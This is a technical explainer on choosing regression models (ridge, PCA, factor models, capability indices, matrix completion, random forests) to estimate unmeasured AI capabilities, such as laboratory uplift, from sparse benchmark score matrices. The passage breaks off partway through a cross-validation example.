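# Choosing among regression models that predict unmeasured AI capabilities from benchmark scores

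## Estimating an AI capability that nobody has measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run an AI model on a benchmark and use its score, usually the percentage of tasks solved, to estimate what the AI model can do in some domain, such as graduate-level science or fixing software bugs. A score matrix collects these scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Many cells are empty because nobody runs every AI model on every benchmark. In the small invented example below, "effort" is a setting for how long the AI model works on a problem before it answers, and a dash marks an empty cell.

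| AI model | Science questions | Coding tasks | Maths contest | Laboratory trial with novices | Work on a real pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2024) | 48 | 31 | 22 | 6 | – |
| B (2025) | 61 | 47 | 45 | 9 | – |
| C (2026), low effort | 79 | 66 | 78 | – | – |
| C (2026), high effort | 83 | 70 | 86 | – | – |
| D (2026) | 85 | – | 90 | – | – |

A developer choosing safeguards for AI model D may want to know how much it would help an untrained person in a laboratory, but nobody has run that trial on D. The target is the capability to be estimated, or the test standing in for it. The scores that D does have can serve as proxies, meaning benchmark scores used to estimate something else. An estimator is a fitted rule that turns proxy scores into an estimate of the target. Analysts usually fit one by regression, using AI models for which both the proxies and the target are known to find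 the formula that best predicts the target from the proxies. In the simplest case, the formula is a straight line, $t = a + bx$, where $t$ is the target and $x$ is a proxy score. The analyst chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the known target values and the line's predictions.

### Why the cell stays empty

Trials with human participants are slow. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave about half of them access to leading AI models on top of the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the results came out the following February. Trials without laboratory work can also take months. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), one group of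 ten participants worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Meanwhile, the leading AI models advance from week to week, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*.

Other tests are too dangerous to run. Testing directly whether an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon would mean letting someone try to make one, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend safe tasks that approximate the dangerous one.

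Measuring a capability can also be expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set AI agents to work on a public contest in speeding up the training of a small language model. It tested only six AI models, allowing each up to $10,000 a run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Measuring it takes about 1,000 runs and at least a week or two per AI model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Building the tests costs even more. In the personal post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR staff member estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars.

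Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, a problem called saturation. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. The best model scored 43.9% when the exam appeared in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and there is hardly any room above that because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable. Their index is $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error.

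By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied had high or very high saturation, but the count depends heavily on how they compute the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. For a 400-question test where the top five scores range from 90% to 93%, the index is 0.89 under their convention and about 0.10 with all 400 questions counted. In their own sensitivity check, counting every question barely changes the ordering of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same category. Saturation is clearly common, but "nearly half" is only a rough estimate of the share of benchmarks affected.

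When the target test saturates, a new AI model's score gives only a lower bound on its capability, and when the proxies saturate, they no longer distinguish new AI models from one another. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) constructs the extreme case, in which AI models solve every available item. The scores-only baseline can then do no better than assign each new AI model the average capability of the older ones. Harder tests solve these problems for a while. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

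### Three cases

A target can go unmeasured in three ways, and they differ in how much an analyst can check.

In case (a), testers have measured the target on similar AI models but not on this one. Moonshot AI reported 43 rows of benchmark scores when it released Kimi K2.5. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiles public scores on 316 benchmarks, with about 24 scores for the average AI model. A benchmark that Moonshot left out may well have scores from other AI models of the same age and strength. D's missing coding score in the invented table is an example of case (a). In this case, the analyst can check the estimation method by hiding a comparable AI model's known score, estimating it, and comparing the estimate with the known score.

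In case (b), testers have measured the target only on older or weaker AI models. The trial by Hong and colleagues used AI models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, so it has no results for later ones. Participants could also switch freely between these AI models, so the trial gives one result for the whole group rather than one for each. Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling such gaps with a regression that uses benchmark scores to predict how much help an AI model gives. The analyst can still hide known results and try to recover them, but that tests the estimator only on the old AI models, not on the new ones in question.

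In case (c), nobody has measured the target on any AI model, and another test stands in for it. The laboratory tasks in the same trial imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants were trying to produce a harmless viral vector. Nobody knows how much any AI model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The trial is therefore a target in case (b) and a stand-in in case (c), and anyone who estimates the real danger of a 2026 AI model from its benchmark scores faces both problems.

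### The quantity to make small

Write $x$ for the list of an AI model's proxy scores, $t$ for its true value on the target, and $f$ for the estimator, so that $f(x)$ is the estimate. A good estimator has a small expected loss on new AI models:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[(t - f(x))^2\right]$$

This measure is the squared error of the estimate, averaged over the AI models that somebody will want estimates for. Squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones. It also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, which is questionable in safety work, since Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous AI model is worse than raising a false alarm.

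Nobody can compute $L(f)$ directly. The formula contains $t$ for the new AI models, and if anyone had those values there would be nothing to estimate. What an analyst can compute is the average squared error on the $n$ AI models whose targets are known:

$$\hat{L}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i - f(x_i))^2$$

This number is a poor substitute because the regression chose $f$ to minimize it, so it makes $f$ look more accurate than it is. It is also an average over the AI models that happen to have been tested, which matters little in case (a) but a lot in case (b).

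Case (c) adds a further difficulty. Call the stand-in test's value $s$ and suppose, generously, that it is on the same scale as $t$. The error then splits into two parts:

$$t - f(x) = (t - s) + (s - f(x))$$

Data on the stand-in $s$ are evidence only about the second bracket. An estimator can predict $s$ perfectly and still be wrong about the target by the full amount of the first bracket, and more data on $s$ will not reveal that error.

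An analyst with several candidate estimators therefore needs a selection rule, which is a procedure that ranks the estimators by something computable and picks one. A common rule picks the estimator with the lowest error on data left out of the fit. The number a rule ranks by can differ greatly from $L(f)$ without doing harm, as long as it puts the estimators in the right order. If the order is wrong, the analyst ends up with a worse estimator whose score looks reassuring.

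### The data every estimator faces

Even after dropping AI models and benchmarks with few scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with under a quarter of the cells filled. The gaps follow a pattern. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, and developers often report different benchmarks for newer models than for older ones. The scores are also noisy. Rerunning the same test can move a score by one to three points, and using different evaluation software can move it by more than five.

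Counting rows also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because public sources often list one AI model several times, at different effort settings, with nearly the same scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one row per AI model because an estimator could otherwise predict the scores at one setting almost directly from those at another. The invented table has five rows but only four AI models.

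With so few rows, overfitting is a constant risk. An estimator overfits when it fits the noise in its data as well as the pattern, and that noise then distorts its predictions for new AI models. In this score matrix, two benchmarks often have only 5 to 12 AI models in common. A regression with five proxies and a constant has six parameters, so on six AI models it can match every target exactly, even if the proxies are random digits. Its zero error on those six is no evidence that it would predict a seventh accurately. To reduce this risk, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted one proxy at a time and combined the separate estimates. Data are even scarcer for targets that are expensive to measure. In the review of public studies of harmful tasks by Vaccaro and colleagues, no study reports how much help was provided by more than three AI models.

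What makes estimation possible at all is that the columns resemble one another. The standard measure of this is the Pearson correlation. Take the $n$ AI models that have scores on both of two benchmarks, and restate each score as the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) by which it lies above or below the mean of those $n$ scores. With $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the restated scores of AI model $i$ on the two benchmarks, the correlation is the average of their products:

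$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i v_i$$

The correlation coefficient equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Between benchmarks it is usually positive and often high, because AI models that do well at coding tend to do well at contest mathematics too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 90% of the variation among 42 AI models with scores on the same four benchmarks.

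The same resemblance is a large part of why estimators disagree about new AI models. Suppose that on every old AI model the coding score $x_1$ and the maths score $x_2$ were equal, and both equalled the target. Then $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ all fit the old data perfectly. If a new AI model scores 80 on coding and 60 on maths, the three estimates are 80, 60 and 100, and there is no reason in the old data to prefer any of them. Real columns are never quite identical, so real data favour one formula slightly, but this may be due to a few points of noise. The analyst then has to make a further assumption about which formulas are plausible, and much of the difference between regression methods is in that assumption.

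## The candidate regression models

The example of the coding and maths scores shows what different regressions assume. Here, four old AI models score 20, 30, 40 and 50 on coding, and each gets the same score on maths and on the target as it does on coding. The new AI model again scores 80 on coding and 60 on maths. Formulas such as $x_1$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ still fit the old data perfectly but give different estimates for the new AI model, so each method below must use something besides fit to the old data to choose one estimate.

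### Preparing the scores

Benchmarks differ in their mean score and spread, so most methods begin by standardizing each benchmark's column of scores, as in calculating a correlation. A score $x$ becomes $z = (x - \bar{x})/s$, where the mean $\bar{x}$ and the standard deviation $s$ can only be calculated from the AI models that have scores on that benchmark.

Percentages are also bounded at 0 and 100. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it, yet both count as one point. The logit transform, $\log\frac{x}{100-x}$, corrects for this by stretching both ends of the scale. On the logit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is 0.70, larger than the step from 50% to 60% (0.41). The S-shaped sigmoid function, $\sigma(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$, converts any estimate $y$ on this scale back to a proportion between 0 and 1.

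Because the logit stretches differences between scores near 0% and 100%, it also magnifies the noise there. If a rerun moves a score from 97% to 99%, the logit changes by 1.12, about as much as it does when a score moves from 50% to 75%. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the analyst first has to lower it to an arbitrary figure such as 99.9%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried the logit and six other options, including square roots, ranks and leaving the scores unchanged. Ranks avoid these problems, but a new AI model that beats all the old ones gets the top rank whether it wins by one point or by thirty.

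### An average and a line

The simplest estimator averages the standardized scores of AI model $m$ over all the proxies it has taken, and then fits a straight line from that average to the target:

$$\hat{t}_m = a + b\,\bar{z}_m$$

In the example, the old scores average 35 in both columns. The new AI model scores 45 points above that average on coding and 25 points above it on maths, or 35 points above on average, so the estimate is 35 + 35 = 70. Only $a$ and $b$ come from the target data, and the rest follows from the decision to weight all proxies equally. If a score matrix has ten maths benchmarks and one biology benchmark, its average mostly measures maths, even when the target is biological.

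One baseline in Zeng and Papailiopoulos assumes that an AI model one standard deviation above average on its other benchmarks will also be one standard deviation above average on the target, so it doesn't use a fitted line.

The analyst can average whichever scores an AI model has, but missing scores can bias the average. Suppose testers run a hard new benchmark only on strong AI models. An AI model in the middle of that group gets a $z$ of 0, while an older AI model that beats a weak group on an easy benchmark may get a $z$ of 1. The average then ranks the older one higher. The line will also predict scores above 100% for strong enough AI models, unless the analyst first takes the logit of the target.

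### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Ordinary multiple regression gives every proxy its own coefficient, and in the example it has no way to choose among the perfect fits. Penalized regression breaks the tie by charging for large coefficients. With $z_{ij}$ for the standardized score of AI model $i$ on proxy $j$, the analyst finds the constant $a$ and the coefficients $b_j$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \Big(t_i - a - \sum_j b_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j |b_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j b_j^2$$

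Ridge regression uses only the penalty on squares ($\lambda_1 = 0$), the lasso uses only the penalty on absolute values ($\lambda_2 = 0$), and the elastic net uses both. The analyst usually sets the strength of the penalties by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts data left out of the fit.

Because ridge squares the coefficients, its penalty is larger for lopsided formulas. The squared coefficients of $2x_1 - x_2$ add up to 5, those of $x_1$ alone to 1, and those of $\frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$ to 0.5. Ridge therefore divides the weight evenly between identical columns, and with a very small penalty it estimates 70 for the new AI model, the same as the plain average. A larger penalty also shrinks the total weight, which pulls the estimate towards the old AI models' mean of 35. With $\lambda_2 = 1$ the estimate is 66, and with $\lambda_2 = 8$ it is 52.5. The pull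 is proportional to the distance from the mean, so it affects the strongest new AI models most.

The lasso handles correlated columns differently. It penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 3 for $2x_1 - x_2$ but 1 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and every blend between them. The penalty therefore rules out the estimate of 100 but leaves all estimates from 60 to 80 tied, before shrinkage. Real columns are never identical, so noise breaks the tie. The lasso tends to keep whichever column fits slightly better and set the other's coefficient to zero, and removing a single AI model from the data can reverse the choice. The benchmarks it keeps are therefore not necessarily the ones that matter. In the elastic net, the penalty on squares restores the even split, while the penalty on absolute values still removes columns that contribute little.

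All three have one coefficient per proxy and a constant, but the penalty takes away some of that freedom. For ridge, the effective number of coefficients is

$$\sum_j \frac{d_j}{d_j + \lambda_2}$$

where $d_j$ is the sum of squares of the standardized data along the $j$-th of its perpendicular main directions. In the example, all the variation lies along one direction, so $d_1 = 8$ and $d_2 = 0$. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the two coefficients count as only 0.89 of a free parameter.

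These regressions need a complete row of proxies for every AI model. With three quarters of the cells empty, the analyst must drop benchmarks, drop AI models or fill the gaps by some other method first. The one-proxy-at-a-time regression of Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoids this. It fits a separate line $f_j$ to the target from each proxy that shares at least five AI models with it. It then keeps the best few, seven at most, and averages their predictions:

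$$\hat{t} = \frac{\sum_j R_j^2\, f_j(x_j)}{\sum_j R_j^2}$$

Here $R_j^2$ is the share of the target's variance that line $j$ accounts for. If the new AI model lacks scores on some of these proxies, the average uses only the rest. If it lacks scores on all of them, the method gives no estimate. In the example, both lines fit perfectly, so the result is the average of 80 and 60.

### Principal components

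Ridge shrinks every direction in the data, especially those with little variation, whereas principal-component regression removes the low-variation directions altogether. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across AI models, then the next one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the example, the first component is the sum of the two scores and the second is their difference, which is zero for every old AI model. An analyst who keeps only the first component and fits a line gets 70. This regression cannot produce the formula $2x_1 - x_2$, because that formula relies on the difference.

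The best-known use of this method on language models is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Scaling laws predict performance from the amount of computation used in training. Fitting one had required a family of AI models trained by the same recipe at several sizes, which most researchers could not afford to train. Ruan and colleagues instead used public scores for 77 AI models from 21 families. They worked in four steps.

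1. They filled the few missing scores, less than 1% of the total, by PCA imputation. This starts by putting the column mean in each gap, runs PCA, replaces the filled-in values with what the first component implies, and repeats until the values settle.
2. They subtracted each benchmark's mean. They did not divide by the standard deviation, since most of the scores already ran from 0 to 1.
3. They kept the first three components, which covered about 97% of the variation. The first was close to a general average, the second emphasized maths and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.
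4. They fitted an S-shaped curve from the components to the target.

With $E$ for the error rate on the target and $S$ for the list of three component scores, the curve is

$$E = h\,\sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)$$

The regression fits five numbers to the target data: the three weights in $\beta$, the constant $\alpha$ and the height $h$. Ruan and colleagues kept $h$ between 0.8 and 1, and most fits ended at 1. When $h$ is 0.8, the error never exceeds 80%, so accuracy never falls below 20%, about what guessing achieves on a five-option test. The curve also allows the error to fall to zero, which is too optimistic for benchmarks with faulty questions.

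Within a family of AI models, the component scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, which links the method to scaling laws. Families differed in how much capability they got from a given amount of computation. An analyst who only wants to estimate a target does not need this relationship, and so can apply the method to AI models whose developers do not disclose their training computation.

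PCA chooses the components without using the target. If the target depends on a skill that hardly varied among the old AI models, the method may discard the direction that predicts it. The method also needs proxy scores with few gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that in their sparse table, a separate regression for each benchmark often has fewer AI models than parameters to fit. They could run the method only after filling in the missing scores, either for the eight best-covered benchmarks or for the whole table.

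### Factor models

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that PCA treats all variation in the scores as evidence of capability. Some of it comes from a benchmark's phrasing, its answer format or chance. A factor model gives that part a separate term:

$$B = LF + E$$

$B$ holds the scores, this time with benchmarks as rows and AI models as columns. $F$ holds each AI model's values on a small number of hidden factors, and $L$ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. $E$ is the remainder specific to each benchmark, with a separate variance for each one. This $E$ is unrelated to the error rate $E$ in the previous formula. PCA amounts to the same equation with $E$ set to zero.

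We can use the correlations between benchmarks to separate the variance a benchmark shares with the others from the variance unique to it, although we observe neither directly. With a single factor and standardized scores, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. For example, if three benchmarks have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the only positive loadings that reproduce all three are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Squaring each loading gives the share of variance that the benchmark has in common with the others (0.81, 0.64 and 0.49), and the rest is unique to it (0.19, 0.36 and 0.51).

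To estimate an AI model's factor value, the analyst weights each score by its loading divided by its unique variance. In this example the weights are in the ratio 3.5 to 1.6 to 1, whereas the first principal component of the same data weights the three scores almost equally, at 1.09 to 1.05 to 1. The factor model therefore relies much more on the benchmark that correlates most strongly with the others. This helps if the unique variance is noise, but gives too little weight to useful evidence if the unique variance reflects a real skill that the target also requires.

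Kearns worked with 4,395 AI models from a public leaderboard and their scores on 19 reasoning tasks, after dropping 181 AI models with incomplete results. These were multiple-choice tasks, so Kearns adapted the logit to start from the guessing rate $c$, which is one divided by the number of options. Apart from a shift and a rescaling, a score $B$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$\log\frac{B - c}{1 - B}$$

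On a two-option task, a score of 75% becomes 0 because it is halfway between the guessing rate and a perfect score. The formula gives no finite value for scores at or below the guessing rate, so those scores need adjusting first.

Kearns also suspected that the largest factor in earlier studies mostly reflected the size of the AI models. The structured capabilities model, the thesis's own proposal, therefore makes each factor depend on size. An AI model's factor values are $w \log n$ plus a remainder, where $n$ is its number of parameters and $w$ has one coefficient per factor. To estimate scores on a task that was not in the factor model, Kearns regressed the task's transformed scores on the factor values, with one coefficient for each of the five factors.

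With $k$ factors and $p$ benchmarks, the basic model has $kp$ loadings and $p$ unique variances. Some of the loadings are redundant because rotating the factors leaves the fit unchanged, so the usual count of free parameters is $kp + p - k(k-1)/2$. For Kearns's data that comes to 104, or 109 with the size coefficients. The thesis's own formula adds the last term instead of subtracting it, giving 124, but Kearns's reported fit statistics match 104. A regression of that size is feasible with data on thousands of AI models, but not with a few dozen. The dependence on size is also a problem for the newest AI models, because their parameter counts are often undisclosed. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, no Anthropic model has a disclosed parameter count, and the only OpenAI model with one is gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public.

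### Capability indices

A capability index reduces all of an AI model's scores to one number. It does so by a method from educational testing, item response theory, which makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, applies it to AI models and combines 41 benchmarks. The expected score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

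$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the AI model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two of the component benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. An AI model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on the first, and about 13 on the second.

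The difficulty term removes the bias that missing scores cause in a plain average. An AI model that scores 50% on a hard benchmark gets a higher capability estimate than one that scores 50% on an easy benchmark, as long as enough AI models have taken both benchmarks to show which is harder.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the first version by least squares, with a small ridge penalty, to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They left out AI models with three scores or fewer. The predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes are halved. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the slope of the WinoGrande benchmark to 1 and its difficulty to 0. That leaves 253 free parameters, with about five scores per parameter.

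Epoch AI now fits the index by Bayesian methods, which produce a range of plausible values for every parameter. The analyst starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the scores. Capabilities and difficulties have wide, flat priors. The slopes and noise levels of different benchmarks share priors whose spread the fit learns from all the data, so a benchmark with few scores stays close to typical values. Observed scores scatter around the expected score $\mu$ according to a beta distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

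$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is benchmark $b$'s noise level at an expected score of 50%. The beta distribution excludes exact zeros and ones, so Epoch AI first moves any score outside the range from 0.001 to 0.999 to the nearer end.

A sampling program then draws thousands of sets of parameters that are compatible with the scores and the priors. Epoch AI rescales each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. An AI model's published index is its average over the draws, with an interval that contains the middle 90% of them. The rescaling fixes the values of the two reference models, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

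Scores near the top carry some information about capability, but less than scores near the middle. As the expected score rises from 50% to 95%, the effect of one index point on the score falls by 81%, while the noise falls by only 56%. Epoch AI therefore indexes an AI model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, though it then uses all of that AI model's scores. The curve also rises all the way to 100%. On an exam with faulty questions, such as MMLU, an AI model that knew everything might score only about 93%, and the missing 7% would count as a shortfall in capability.

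The index does not yet say anything about a target outside its component benchmarks. For that the analyst needs a second regression, from $C_m$ to the target, with an intercept and a slope. Ho and colleagues fitted one for METR's time horizon on a random 60% of the AI models that METR had measured:

$$\text{time horizon} = \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$$

On their scale, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 at high effort is 0.56, which multiplies the estimated horizon by eight. An error of 0.19 in $C_m$ would double or halve the estimate. The second regression treats $C_m$ as exactly known, so its error margin omits this uncertainty. With the Bayesian version, an analyst could include it by repeating the second regression for each draw. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applies the same kind of second regression to an index that Anthropic calculates partly from internal benchmarks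 and publishes in its system cards, the documents that describe each new AI model.

In the running example, the target has the same curve as the two proxies, and a least-squares fit again gives 70. Any index must give a single answer here, because it cannot represent an AI model that is much better at coding than at maths. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

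### Low-rank matrix completion

The methods so far treat the target separately from the proxies. Matrix completion instead treats it as one more column of the score matrix and fills in all the empty cells at once. It assumes that the matrix has low rank, meaning that a few numbers for each AI model and a few for each benchmark are enough to approximate it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos propose a matrix-completion estimator called BenchPress.

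1. Take the logit of every percentage score, after moving scores of 0 and 100 slightly inwards. Leave other scales, such as chess-style ratings, as they are.
2. Standardize each column, using the scores that are present.
3. Calculate an offset for each AI model and each benchmark from the averages of their known cells.
4. Give every AI model $m$ two numbers, $u_m$, and every benchmark $b$ two numbers, $v_b$, whose products account for what the offsets leave unexplained.
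5. Reverse the standardization and the logit, and limit percentage estimates to the range from 0 to 100.

On the transformed scale, the estimate for a cell is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_m \cdot v_b$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all known cells, $\bar{x}_m$ that of the AI model's row and $\bar{x}_b$ that of the benchmark's column. Standardization has already made every column average zero, and with it the overall average, so the formula reduces to $\bar{x}_m + u_m \cdot v_b$. The first term is the AI model's average standardized score, as in the simplest estimator of all, and the second is a correction for its particular strengths and weaknesses. This also means that "rank 2" describes only the correction. With the row averages included, the fitted table can have rank 3.

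Fitting the correction means choosing all the $u_m$ and $v_b$ to minimize the squared error on the known cells plus a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ times the sum of their squares. Solving for both sets at once is hard, but if the benchmark numbers are fixed, finding each AI model's two numbers is an ordinary ridge regression. With $r_{mb}$ for what the offsets leave unexplained and $I$ for the identity matrix, the solution is

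$$u_m = \Big(\sum_b v_b v_b^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_b r_{mb}\, v_b$$

where the sums run over the benchmarks that the AI model has taken. The program then fixes the AI models' numbers, solves for the benchmarks' numbers in the same way, and goes back and forth until the values settle. The name for this procedure is alternating least squares. Different random starting values can lead to different solutions, so BenchPress averages the results of ten starts.

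For the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used, $u$ and $v$ contain 434 numbers, compared with 2,604 known scores. The penalty matters most where there are few scores. If only a handful of AI models have scores on the target, its $v_b$ shrinks towards zero, and BenchPress relies mostly on the AI model's average and the target column's mean and spread. If the target has no scores, that mean and spread cannot be calculated, so BenchPress cannot give an estimate. In the running example, the average on the logit scale converts back to 71.

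### Tree ensembles

A regression tree divides the AI models into groups with yes-or-no questions about their proxy scores, such as whether the coding score is above 35. It estimates a new AI model's target value as the average in that AI model's group. The fitting program picks the questions that most reduce the squared error within the groups. A single tree is unstable, so analysts combine many. A random forest fits each tree to a random resample of the data and averages the trees' predictions.

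Trees assume no particular shape for the relation between proxies and target, and they can represent thresholds and interactions that a straight line misses. The splits depend only on the order of the proxy scores, so taking logits of the proxies makes practically no difference. However, a dataset with few AI models allows few splits. If every group must contain at least five AI models, a dataset of twelve allows only two groups, so the tree can predict only two different values. Some programs send AI models with a missing score down a default branch, while others need missing scores filled in first.

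The more serious limitation concerns AI models stronger than any in the data. A random forest's estimate is a weighted average of old target values,

$$\hat{t}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, t_i$$

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. It can never exceed the highest $t_i$. In the running example that is 50, so the forest's estimate for the new AI model is at most 50, when even the lower of its two proxy scores is 60. Boosted trees, which add up a sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, can go slightly beyond the old range. But their estimates are also flat past the last split, so they cannot continue a trend. Nearest-neighbour methods, which average the target scores of the most similar AI models, have the same ceiling as forests.

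### Counting what the target data must determine

A method's total parameter count can be misleading when the target is expensive to measure and target data are therefore scarce, so the table counts only the parameters that each method fits to those data. The Epoch Capabilities Index has hundreds of parameters, but it fits nearly all of them to ordinary benchmark scores and only the two in the second regression to target data. A ridge regression on twenty proxies has just twenty-one parameters, but it fits all of them to target data.

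| Estimator | Numbers taken from target data | Missing proxy scores | Near 0% and 100% | Beyond the old AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and line | 2 | Averages what is there; biased if stronger AI models take harder tests | No limits unless the target is on a logit scale | Continues the line |
| Ridge, lasso, elastic net | One per proxy plus a constant, restrained by the penalty | Needs complete rows | No limits unless the target is on a logit scale | Continues the trend, with a pull towards the old average |
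| Observational scaling law | 5 | Fills small gaps by PCA; needs a dense block | S-curve with an adjustable floor | Continues the S-curve |
| Structured capabilities model | 5 with five factors | Kearns dropped incomplete rows | Logit that starts at the guessing rate | Continues the S-curve; needs the parameter count |
| Epoch Capabilities Index and second regression | 2 | Uses the known scores; needs four in the middle range | S-curve for the proxies; depends on the second regression for the target | Continues the second regression |
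| BenchPress | 4 (mean, spread and two weights) | Uses the known scores | Logit, with estimates limited to 0–100 | Continues the S-curve |
| Random forest | Grows with the data | Depends on the program | Stays within the old target values | Flat; never exceeds the highest old target |

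## How cross-validation ranks the candidates

A ridge regression, a capability index and a random forest can give three different estimates for the same new AI model. Cross-validation ranks these candidates by hiding AI models whose target values are known and checking how closely each candidate predicts those values. It can only separate candidates that make different predictions for the hidden AI models. In the earlier example with identical coding and maths scores, the three formulas tie because each predicts every hidden AI model perfectly, although they disagree about the new one.

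### The procedure

K-fold cross-validation has six steps.

1. Divide the $n$ AI models at random into $K$ groups of about equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the estimator on the rest.
3. Predict the target for each AI model in that fold and record the squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has been set aside once.
5. Average the $n$ squared errors. The square root of the average, the RMSE, is in the target's own units.
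6. Do the same for every candidate, using the same folds, and pick the one with the lowest error.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case $K = n$, where each fold holds a single AI model.

The number of folds matters more than usual when data are scarce, because each fit has fewer AI models to learn from than the final fit will have. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give results from which the size of the effect follows for ordinary least squares. If the true relation is linear with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the $p$ proxies are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected squared error on a new AI model is

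$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

With twelve AI models and five proxies, the expected squared prediction error is $1.83\sigma^2$. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the regression on eleven AI models at a time, so its estimate is about $2.00\sigma^2$. Four-fold cross-validation fits on nine, so its estimate is about $2.67\sigma^2$. With one proxy, the three values are $1.10\sigma^2$, $1.11\sigma^2$ and $1.14\sigma^2$. Using few folds therefore inflates the estimated error more for the larger regression, which can change the ranking.

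Random folds also make the ranking depend partly on chance. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2014) found that different divisions of the same data can favour different settings, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times and averaged the results. Leave-one-out cross-validation has only one possible division, and it is usually the better default when the data cover a dozen AI models.

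### Five AI models, two candidates

Suppose that five AI models have values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some index $x$, and 10, 22, 28, 42 and 48 on the target $t$. One candidate is a straight line and the other a quadratic. Least squares gives

$$\hat{t} = 1.2 + 9.6x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{t} = -0.8 + 11.31x - 0.286x^2$$

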